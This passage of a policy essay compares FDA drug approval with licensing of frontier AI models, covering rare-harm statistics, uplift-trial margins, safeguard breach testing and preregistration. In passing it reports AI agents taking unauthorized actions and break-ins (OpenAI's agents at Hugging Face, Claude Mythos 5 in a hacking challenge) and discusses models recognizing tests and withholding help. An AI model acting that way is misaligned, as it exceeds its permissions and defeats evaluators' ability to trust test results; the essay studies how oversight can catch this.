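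A drug is the same molecule in every pharmacy, but a customer can fine-tune a model (train it further on new examples) or connect it to new tools, and either change can make it more dangerous. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product. If every change counted, the agency would get more applications than it could review, and if none did, approval would be a poor guide to the model people actually used. The regulator would also learn more slowly than FDA, which can pool the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same drug. An accident with one version of a model may reveal little about another.

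An unapproved drug on a shelf hurts almost nobody, but an unreleased model can be stolen or cause trouble while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. A gate at release would come too late for these risks, which is the main argument for Salvador's first gate.

Drug reviewers also know where to look for harm. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and doctors have decades of data on how often this happens and how serious the outcomes are. With AI, some harms are easy to name but hard to assign a probability, and others have not occurred to anyone. Red-teaming helps mainly with harms that testers can imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

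Finally, most drugs harm only the people who take them, and those people can read the warnings and decide whether the risk is worth it. The victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model, and may live in a country whose government had no say in its release. Requiring approval in one country therefore protects people much less if developers elsewhere don't need it. Carpenter and Ezell think common international standards would matter far more for AI than for medicine. They offer the encouraging precedent of European drug regulation, which used to be looser than American regulation but became stricter, rather than leading the United States to loosen its own.

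Enforcement would be harder too. Doctors and insurers make it difficult to sell an unapproved drug on a large scale, and AI has no comparable network. Data-centre companies could notice a very large training run, but not every later modification. Even the FDA has trouble with enforcement once a product is on sale. Companies committed to 85 follow-up studies of drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments.

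Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approval regulation may not exist yet. That doesn't mean it can't work, since the FDA also started without them. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the government act only against drugs already on the market. Review before sale began in the 1930s, after a poisonous medicine killed about a hundred Americans, and the agency's methods improved as statistics and pharmacology advanced. Regulators could learn enough from lighter AI rules, such as registration and incident reporting, to develop stronger ones.

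The problem with this plan, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, is that the most severe risks could create a situation that is hard to escape. A country can learn from a medicine that kills a hundred people, but it would be reckless to wait to learn about engineered viruses the same way.

Some of their objections have weakened since 2024. Governments know which companies build the strongest models, and most of those companies now publish frameworks and test results. The models' break-ins have also given regulators real accidents to study, at least in cybersecurity. But there are still no reliable indicators of catastrophic risk, and Carpenter and Ezell considered this lack perhaps the most important obstacle.

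### Approval makes companies find things out

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency. The institute, a critic of the technology industry, focuses more on how FDA's power affects companies before FDA makes any decision. It cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to research them.

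Requiring approval would give developers a reason to collect better evidence, which is a better argument for it than the idea that regulators are wiser than companies. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial was too small to rule out a doubling of the novices' success rate, and no developer currently has to pay for a larger one. If developers could not release a model until the data ruled out a doubling, they would pay for a larger trial or find a faster way to answer the question.

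The AI Now Institute also argues that regulators have the most leverage before a product reaches the market. The delays in confirmatory trials after accelerated approval support this, since companies had less reason to hurry once they could sell the drug.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reached a similar view in *Safe before sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2023). It wanted developers to have to prove a model's safety at several approval points during development. It also considered approval for companies that build products on someone else's model, since their choices affect the risk. But these companies often know less about the model than its developer, and may not be able to test it properly.

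AI Now thinks the FDA's approach works best for finished applications. A program that reads chest X-rays has a defined purpose, and investigators can count its mistakes and compare them with a radiologist's. A general-purpose model has no defined purpose, so nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong. This is a problem for proposals to create an FDA for frontier models, because those are the AI systems the drug model fits worst. For general-purpose models, AI Now suggests looking at how financial regulators handle risks to the whole banking system.

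AI Now thinks AI policy has also paid too little attention to benefits. The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks. AI developers describe their products' benefits at length, but their thresholds rarely require them to measure them. Without measurements, a regulator can't tell what people lose when it delays a model.

### Who wanted what in 2026

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, made the simplest proposal. He said on a podcast in October that AI companies should have to convince a regulator that a product is safe before releasing it, as drug companies do at a cost of around a billion dollars, according to a Chinese news report (IT之家, *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*, 2026). A week later, he and Yoshua Bengio, another leading researcher, joined 400 scientists in calling for an international regulator (Nichols, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join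 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026).

Dario Amodei made a more detailed proposal in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that Anthropic had supported transparency laws while the risks were unclear, but that the risks had now arrived. He wants qualified third parties to test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks. He compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, and also mentions cars and drugs. Two days after he published the essay, the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's models without any of the protections against arbitrary decisions that he had asked for.

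The framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay is further from drug approval than the comparison with aircraft implies, because developers would not need government approval before releasing a model. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. At least one independent evaluator would regularly examine each developer's models and publish a review of its risk report. An agency could act if it found a violation, such as too little access for the evaluator, or if the developer or evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models, or limits on models already in use.

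Under one option in the framework, the agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk. This would make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked. It would also stop an official like FDA's statistician on Makena from objecting to evidence that everyone else had accepted. The decision would depend heavily on the evaluator's opinion, so developers would have a reason to hire a lenient evaluator. Anthropic anticipates this and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the good ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. Random assignment matters more than the ratings, because ratings do little if developers can still choose their evaluators.

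The framework also admits that a mature group of independent evaluators doesn't yet exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, depend on prerequisites that OpenAI did not spell out.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, would start with voluntary tests. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes his plan for a body modelled on FINRA, the private organization that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Developers would share models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model, including open and foreign ones, would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States.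 This second stage would be real approval regulation. Starting with voluntary tests is sensible, since a test that doesn't work is worse when it is compulsory. But Hassabis would need to say what would prove the tests reliable, or the voluntary stage could last indefinitely.

The industry would pay for this body, and FDA's experience suggests some caution about that. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Worst of Both Worlds* (2026), the companies FDA regulates fund nearly half its budget, mostly through fees for reviewing their products. AI Now accepts that the fees give FDA enough staff but objects that the agency must regularly account for its budget to the companies that pay the fees. Hassabis wants a majority of the board members to be independent, which would help. A fixed levy on all developers would also help, because no company could threaten to take its fees elsewhere.

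Critics suspect that the companies want strict rules for their own benefit. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that Amodei's proposal would bring new accusations that Anthropic was trying to lock in its dominance. The suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can afford tests that would ruin a small one. The revenue and spending limits in Anthropic's framework reduce the problem by exempting small developers, though they would also exempt one with a dangerous model.

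The Cato Institute (2026) opposes any system in which officials decide when a model is safe enough to release. It expects that companies would capture the regulator and that politicians would misuse it. It also argues that the White House process may already amount to an FDA for AI, because nobody knows what would make a model safe enough under that process.

FDA's dealings with Biogen over aducanumab and the White House's pressure on the agency over vaccines both support Cato's argument. But the pressure over vaccines failed partly because FDA's standard was public, so the secrecy Cato complains about is a good reason to publish the standard. It is a weaker reason to have no standard, because officials can block a model even without a licensing law, as the episodes of June 2026 show.

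### Harms too rare to count

Drug trials measure things that happen often, such as infections during a pandemic or common side effects, whereas most AI capability thresholds concern events that have never happened and would be intolerable even once.

Suppose a drug causes fatal liver failure in one patient in 10,000. If a million people take it, about 100 will die. A trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has only a 26% chance of seeing a death from liver failure, so the FDA might well approve it. But the deaths will come one at a time. By the time 30,000 people have taken the drug, there is a 95% chance that at least one has died, and a watchful regulator can warn doctors or withdraw the drug before most of the 100 deaths occur.

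Now suppose that releasing an AI model creates a one-in-1,000 chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected number of deaths is again 100. But in 999 cases out of 1,000, nobody dies and monitoring finds nothing wrong. In the remaining case, the first warning may be the attack itself. Monitoring after release helps drug regulators correct many of their mistakes, but it is much less useful here.

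Larger tests don't solve the problem either. If testers run *n* independent trials and see no failures, the upper end of the 95% confidence range for the failure rate is about:

3 / *n*

If 3,000 trials produce no failures, testers can rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000. That would be impressive for many products, but popular AI models have a very large number of users. If people started a billion conversations a week and one in ten billion led to a successful attack, there would be an attack about every ten weeks. Testers would need some 30 billion conversations without a successful attack to rule out a rate that high. The conversations would also have to resemble those of determined attackers, and the model would have to behave as it does when it isn't being tested.

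Engineers often estimate the risk of rare disasters by breaking them into steps and estimating each one. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to get a model's help with a weapon, and 5% get past the safeguards. If each of those 50 people has a one in 1,000 chance of carrying out an attack, there will be one attack every 20 years on average. Testers can measure the 5% fairly well because they can attack the safeguards as often as they like, but they can't run repeated tests of how many people would go on to carry out an attack. If that chance could be anywhere from one in 100,000 to one in 100, the estimate runs from one attack every 2,000 years to one every two years. Even a perfect measurement of the safeguards would hardly narrow that range.

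Drug-style trials can still be useful. A randomized trial can measure uplift on a single laboratory task, because that uplift is an average effect, much like the effect of a medicine. Some dangerous behaviour also happens often enough to measure, such as Claude Mythos 5's unauthorized actions in AISI's hacking challenge. But it is much easier for a trial to show that a model is too dangerous to release than to show that it is safe.

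### What each mistake costs

A regulator can make two kinds of mistake: approving something harmful or useless, and rejecting something good. For a trial of a given size, reducing the chance of one increases the chance of the other. The FDA's usual significance level gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing a trial, whatever the disease.

Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat questioned this in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019). They estimated how much harm each mistake does, using US data on the death and disability each disease causes, and calculated which trial size and significance level would minimize the expected harm to patients. Their method, Bayesian decision analysis, also uses an estimate, made before the trial, of how likely the drug is to work.

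For pancreatic cancer, the best significance level was between about 24% and 28%, roughly ten times the usual one. Most patients die soon after diagnosis and have few good treatments, so rejecting a drug that works does great harm, while approving a useless one adds side effects to an illness that was already likely to kill them. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best level was about 1.2% to 1.5%, so the usual standard was slightly too lenient.

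A simplified version of the calculation works for AI. Suppose a test gives each model a safety score. Dangerous models score 0 on average and safe ones score *d*, with the random error in a score having a standard deviation of 1. The release threshold that minimizes the expected cost is:

threshold = *d*/2 + ln(*K*)/*d*

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and *K* combines the costs with the odds:

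*K* = (chance the model is dangerous × cost of wrongly releasing it) / (chance it is safe × cost of wrongly delaying it)

The table uses *d* = 3.24, which matches a drug trial with a 90% chance of detecting a real effect at the 2.5% significance level. It also assumes the model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous.

| Cost of a wrong release, compared with a wrong delay | Chance that a dangerous model passes | Chance that a safe model fails |
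|---|---|---|
| One-tenth as much | 18% | 1% |
| The same | 5% | 5% |
| 3 times as much | 2.5% | 10% |
| 10 times as much | 1% | 18% |
| 100 times as much | 0.12% | 42% |
| 1,000 times as much | 0.009% | 70% |

At even odds, the usual drug standard (third row) suits a regulator who thinks a bad approval is about three times as harmful as a wrongful refusal. Someone who thinks the ratio for AI is 1,000 would set a far stricter threshold, at which the same test would block 70% of safe models.

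A better test would reduce both kinds of error. With four times as much data, the best threshold at a ratio of 1,000 would block only about 1.5% of safe models, and a dangerous model would pass about once in 120,000 attempts. But the second figure holds only if chance is the only source of error. If one dangerous model in 100 can recognize the test and behave well during it, about one in 100 will pass no matter how much data the testers collect.

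The threshold depends as much on the odds that a model is dangerous as on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If one model in 100 is dangerous and approving a dangerous model is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a safe one, the threshold is almost the same as if half of models were dangerous and approving one were 10 times as bad. Two people who agree about how bad a catastrophe would be can therefore still disagree about how strict a test should be. Isakov and colleagues could draw on records of how many people each disease kills. Nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes, so a regulator would have to choose both the odds and the ratio of harms largely by judgment. It should at least publish them so that critics can dispute them without having to guess what they are.

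Releasing a dangerous model isn't always much worse than delaying a safe one. In the earlier example, a dangerous model causes 100 expected deaths. If delaying a safe model for a month causes one death, the wrong release is 100 times as bad as the wrong delay. If hospitals would have used the safe model to stop cyberattacks, and the delay causes 100 deaths, the two mistakes are equally bad and a 5% threshold is about right.

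Opponents of licensing often point to delays in medicine. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. The agency did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978, and the essay cites estimates that such delays cause thousands of deaths a year. This is a serious warning about a regulator that can withhold approval indefinitely, but it applies less to a 30-day review, particularly when customers can use the previous model in the meantime. They then miss only the new model's improvements for a month. A developer can also release a safe model later, once it has better evidence.

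The right threshold for a model can also depend on how the developer releases it. If the developer offers it only to security teams, who may lose a lot by waiting, a wrong release might do ten times as much harm as a wrong delay. At that ratio, the table allows a dangerous model a 1% chance of passing. If the developer publishes the weights, which it can't recall, the ratio might be 1,000, and the allowed chance falls below one in 10,000.

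## How would one write an AI threshold that can fail a model?

A model can fail a threshold only if someone writes down, before the test, which results would count as failure. The table below illustrates this for one danger, a model helping novices make a biological weapon. No developer or regulator has adopted this example, and a real threshold would need better-supported numbers.

| Part | Illustrative rule |
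|---|---|
| Harm | Someone without laboratory training uses the model to make and release a known virus, killing thousands |
| Measure | The share of novices who finish a set of harmless laboratory tasks in eight weeks |
| Comparison | 400 novices with the model and the internet, 400 with the internet but no AI, and 100 with the internet and a human tutor |
| Number | The data must rule out both an uplift of 10 percentage points and a doubling of the success rate |
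| Elicitation | No safeguards, the best available tools, and a fixed amount of expert effort |
| Judge | An outside evaluator that the developer does not choose |
| Locking date | Before the model's training ends |
| Amendments | Public, with reasons, and only before anyone sees results |
| If the model passes | The developer may release it without special biological safeguards |
| If it fails | The developer may release it only if its safeguards pass a separate test |
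| If the result is unclear | The developer must treat the model as having failed until a larger trial settles the question |

### From the harm to a number

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung compare capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which limit how likely and how severe a harm may be. Society cares about the risk, but estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. They therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, but basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

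Suppose a government will accept at most one extra attack every 1,000 years. Suppose also that 20 people a year try, and that someone who masters the laboratory work has a 1 in 2,000 chance of overcoming every other obstacle. The largest acceptable uplift is then:

0.001 / (20 × 1/2,000) = 0.10, or 10 percentage points

The inputs are guesses, and the answer depends heavily on them. If 200 people a year try, the margin falls to 1 point, and a trial would need about 19,000 people in each group. A company could also choose inputs that give the answer it wants. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors to estimate different steps, which would make the result harder to manipulate.

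One extra attack in 1,000 years may also be far too many. Koessler and colleagues report that other industries' limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. With the same inputs, even the loosest of these would give a margin of 0.01 percentage points, too small for any trial to test. A 10-point margin therefore reflects what a trial can measure as much as what society should accept, and it can't be the only protection.

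Published proposals allow more uplift. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would treat a model as intolerable if it raised an attacker's chance of success by 25 percentage points. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting AI tests, includes an invented example with five warning signs, any three of which would raise the model's risk level. One of the five is 30 points of novice uplift. If 10% of novices succeed without AI, a model could more than triple that rate without reaching either figure.

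Koessler and colleagues want thresholds to use absolute increases, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Absolute increases make sense for comparing dangers, but an absolute margin can be too lenient when few people succeed at a task. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the upper end of the interval for the difference in success rates was about 6 or 7 percentage points, so the models would have met a 10-point margin even though the data were compatible with AI multiplying the success rate by 2.6. The illustrative rule therefore also requires the data to rule out a doubling of the success rate.

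### Ruling out a dangerous effect

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new drug is unacceptably worse than an old one. In *Some essential considerations in the design and conduct of non-inferiority trials*, Fleming, Odem-Davis and colleagues (2011) explain that such a trial usually has to rule out a loss of effectiveness greater than the margin, which is the most that would be acceptable. The European drug regulator, EMA, recommends that companies state the margin in the trial's protocol, justify it on clinical and statistical grounds, and show that the whole 95% confidence interval lies on the acceptable side of it.

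For an AI model, the margin is the largest acceptable uplift. If *a* is the success rate with the model, *b* is the rate without it, and *n* is the number of people in each group, the upper end of the interval is approximately:

(*a* − *b*) + 1.96 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + *b*(1 − *b*)/*n*)

| People per group | Success without the model | Success with it | Upper end of the interval for uplift | Statistically significant? | Rules out 10 points? |
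|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 12% | 10.7 points | No | No |
| 100 | 10% | 19% | 18.7 points | No | No |
| 400 | 10% | 12% | 6.3 points | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 10% | 13% | 5.0 points | Yes | Yes |

If a developer only had to report "no significant uplift", it could clear the model in all of the first three trials, including the one where the success rate nearly doubled. Under the margin rule, the model doesn't pass in either trial with 100 people per group, but it does in the trial with 400 per group. That larger trial also rules out a doubling, because the upper end of the interval for the ratio of success rates is about 1.8.

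The largest trial finds a real but small uplift, and the model still passes. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns against calling every statistically significant effect intolerable, because that would discourage developers from running sensitive tests.

In the illustration, a model fails if the best estimate of its uplift reaches 10 percentage points or a doubling of the success rate. The result is unclear if only the upper end of either interval reaches its threshold. Like the FDA's 50% and 30% rule for vaccines, this rule uses both an estimate and one end of its interval. If 10% of novices succeed without AI, a model that gives no uplift would pass about nine times in ten. A model that doubles the success rate would pass about once in 40 trials, fail about half the time, and get an unclear result in the rest.

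After an unclear result, the evaluator could enlarge the trial once, adding a preset number of participants. Repeated extensions would give a dangerous model more chances to pass by luck.

### Making sure the trial could find a danger

Mistakes that make the two groups look alike would help the developer. Suppose a model raises success from 10% to 20% among people who use it properly, but half the participants barely use it. The group's success rate would be about 15%, and with 400 people per group the upper end of the interval would be about 9.6 points. The model would meet the 10-point condition because participants used it too little.

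The group with human tutors helps to check whether the trial can detect useful assistance. If 30% of tutored novices succeed and 10% of the others do, it can. If tutoring makes no difference, the tasks may be too hard or the participants may not be trying, so the result is inconclusive however small the model's measured uplift is.

The main comparison group should have no AI. Comparing a new model with last year's, as a developer might prefer, would make the uplift look smaller and allow an AI version of bio-creep. If five successive models each added 9 points, none would reach the 10-point margin, but together they would raise the success rate from 10% to 55%.

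Keeping people from using AI is becoming difficult because search engines now include AI answers. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the devices they supplied, and only 4 of the 76 people in the internet group reported using AI, in at most a quarter of their sessions. McCaslin and colleagues warn that participants may use AI after hours or help one another.

Elicitation also needs a fixed amount of effort, because a developer could otherwise stop as soon as the results looked safe. In the illustration, the evaluator's specialists might spend 500 hours finding the best ways to use the model for laboratory work, then give the novices their instructions and tools. McCaslin and colleagues suggest, for example, that a live video feed from the laboratory bench might help a model troubleshoot. Everyone should receive the same general training in using AI, in case the training itself teaches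 some biology.

The model might also recognize the trial and withhold help. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* tentatively proposes treating a model as an intolerable risk if it can tell tests from real use at least 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, unless there is strong evidence that it is well aligned. But the paper acknowledges that a model could hide this ability by guessing. A more modest rule would count the result as inconclusive if the evaluator found good evidence that the model was holding back.

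### Who decides, and when

According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, between 51% and 78% of AI experts in one survey agreed that third parties should set thresholds for intolerable risk. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* sensibly has the regulator list the requirements for release and the developer plan an experiment to meet each one. The developer can then use its knowledge of the model without choosing its own pass mark.

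Drug companies can finish an analysis plan while a trial is still blinded, but AI developers learn about a model by using it, so they need to commit to a rule earlier. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes researchers who did so before the models they would test existed. They tried their method on 14 existing models, then registered the full protocol on March 25, 2026, including rules for deciding which future models would count. They later applied it to six models released after that date, using the first, Grok 4.20, as the main test and the other five to check whether the result lasted.

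The plan should also disclose what its authors already know. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template in which researchers report how many prompts they tried and which models they used during development. Because AI experiments are so cheap, someone could otherwise run hundreds and register only the version that gave a convenient answer. If an AI model grades the results, the researchers must also specify its version and instructions. A developer could give sensitive details of a biology test to a government institute instead of publishing them.

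Some changes to a threshold are harmless and even necessary. Hong and colleagues lowered the amount of DNA participants had to produce for one intermediate goal from 5 micrograms to 1, to match what the laboratory kits could handle. They did this before anyone had submitted a sample.

*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) is a good example of how to record such changes. The experiment's public log contains three amendments, each dated before the runs it applied to. One was needed because a model's provider rejected a technical setting. The rule for interpreting the results also allowed an inconclusive finding, but anyone reporting one had to state what had prevented a conclusion and what would resolve it. An AI threshold should require the same, so that inconclusive results can't be used as an excuse indefinitely.

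In the illustration, the evaluator can approve corrections to the method before anyone sees results. Only the regulator can change the 10-point margin, and only for models that have not begun training.

### Testing the safeguards

A model that fails the uplift trial may still be safe to release if its safeguards stop people from getting the dangerous help. Finding no breaches in those safeguards means little if testers make only a few attempts, because the 3/*n* rule applies here too. The rule comes from setting (1 − *p*)^*n*, the chance of seeing no breaches in *n* attempts that each succeed with probability *p*, equal to 5% and solving for *p*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* urges surgeons to use this rule when none of their patients has had a complication, rather than assume the operation is safe.

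| Attempts | Breaches allowed | Breach rate ruled out | Chance that safeguards with a 0.1% breach rate pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | About 10% | 97% |
| 300 | 0 | About 1% | 74% |
| 630 | 2 | About 1% | 97% |

Requiring no breaches in 300 attempts would reject a quarter of very good safeguards by chance. Allowing up to two breaches in 630 attempts is just as effective at rejecting a safeguard with a 1% breach rate, and it rejects far fewer good ones. The illustration therefore uses 630 attempts.

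These figures apply only if the attempts resemble real attacks. Three hundred rewordings of the same trick are closer to one attempt than to 300. The definition of an attempt matters too, because a 1% chance of a breach per message is much more dangerous than a 1% chance per day of work. In the illustration, one attempt is a full day's work by a skilled attacker, and twenty attackers could finish the test in a little over six weeks.

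The rule must also limit retests. Safeguards with a 1% breach rate have about a 5% chance of passing, but a developer that tried five times, with changes that didn't lower that rate, would have a 22% chance of passing at least once. A developer that failed could retest once, against new attackers, and would have to explain what it had changed.

### A provisional release that ends

An eight-week trial is a long wait for a developer, and some users may need the model sooner. The threshold could therefore allow a provisional release while the trial runs, if the safeguards have survived 30 attempts without a breach. That leaves a breach rate of up to about 10% open, so the release would need strict limits:

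- **Scope:** Only verified organizations may use the model, on computers the developer controls. The developer may not publish the weights.
- **Expiry:** Access ends after 120 days and the developer cannot renew it.
- **Follow-up study:** The uplift trial must have enrolled all its participants before access begins.
- **Withdrawal:** Access ends early if the model fails the trial, if the trial falls three weeks behind schedule, or if testers find a way past the safeguards that the developer can't close within three days.

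FDA had to protect its vaccine trials in a similar way. Fink told the agency's advisers in 2020 that an EUA was not, by itself, a reason to tell volunteers in the placebo group that they had received a placebo and offer them the vaccine. FDA wanted the trials to continue because it would need longer follow-up for full approval. A public release of an AI model could spoil an uplift trial, since people in the comparison group could use the model at home. Limiting access to verified organizations protects the trial as well as the public.

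A developer could get around the expiry date by releasing a slightly newer model every 120 days and never waiting for a trial to finish. A successor should therefore not get a provisional release until the results of the previous model's trial have been reported. This rule would burden companies that release models every few weeks, but without it the provisional route would become the normal one.

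The trial would also be expensive. If each of the 900 participants worked 156 hours, as in Hong and colleagues' trial, and earned $30 an hour, their pay alone would be about $4.2 million. A large drug trial can still cost far more.

### Do fixed tests go stale?

Anthropic says in its current policy that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is the main objection to fixing anything in advance, and it is serious. Models can outgrow a test within months, and a trial designed around chatbots might miss the help that novices get from newer tools. Hong and colleagues note that specialized biology models released since their trial make far fewer of the errors that hindered their participants.

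But a test can go out of date while the decision rule still holds. A new benchmark doesn't change how much extra risk of an attack people should accept, who should judge the result, or what should happen after a failure. A regulator could lock those parts of the rule and let the evaluator replace the test until anyone sees the new model's results.

The evaluator would first have to run the old and new tests on earlier models and show that the new test detected danger at least as well. Once several models had gone through both the laboratory trial and a one-week computer test, the evaluator could use the computer test alone for similar models, much as the FDA judged children's vaccines by antibody levels. The evaluator would still run the laboratory trial when a model worked differently or scored close to the limit.

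This compromise has weaknesses. The link between the two tests could break without anyone noticing, as it did with some surrogates in medicine. It is also hard to prove that nobody has seen a model's results, which is another reason to let an outsider choose the replacement test.

A locked rule can also miss a danger that nobody thought of, so unplanned evidence should be able to count against a model but not in its favour. If staff happen to discover that a model can guide a novice through a step that the trial left out, the result should change from a pass to unclear. Some developers might respond by looking less carefully, but they would have less reason to do so than if the result became an automatic failure, because they could still offer the model to verified users while they investigated.

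### Which parts already exist

Developers and governments already use several of these parts, though no company's policy combines them.

| Part | Closest existing example |
|---|---|
| Harm | Anthropic and OpenAI both describe models that help novices make known biological weapons |
| Comparison | OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021 |
| Number | An earlier Anthropic warning line was a 25-point gain in accuracy, and Google once used a tenfold cut in the cost of cyberattacks |
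| Judge | Anthropic's policy requires outside review of some risk reports |
| Locking date | The EU code makes companies describe a risk tier that their model hasn't reached |
| Amendments | Anthropic publishes a log of changes, and California requires companies to explain significant changes within 30 days |
| Unclear results | OpenAI and Anthropic have both added safeguards when they could not rule out a dangerous ability |
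| Safeguards | OpenAI commits to specifying how effective each safeguard must be |

Two recent proposals would add some of what is missing. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks whether evaluators published a timestamped plan before building a test, including how they would choose its tasks. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion, and whether they had registered this publicly or with a credible third party. Both deal with what developers report, so a developer could follow both fully and still choose a margin that no model would reach.

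Anthropic's current biological threshold covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training. Suppose 10% of these people succeed without a model and 19% succeed with it. Anthropic could say this isn't significant help and a critic could say it is, and both readings would be consistent with the policy.
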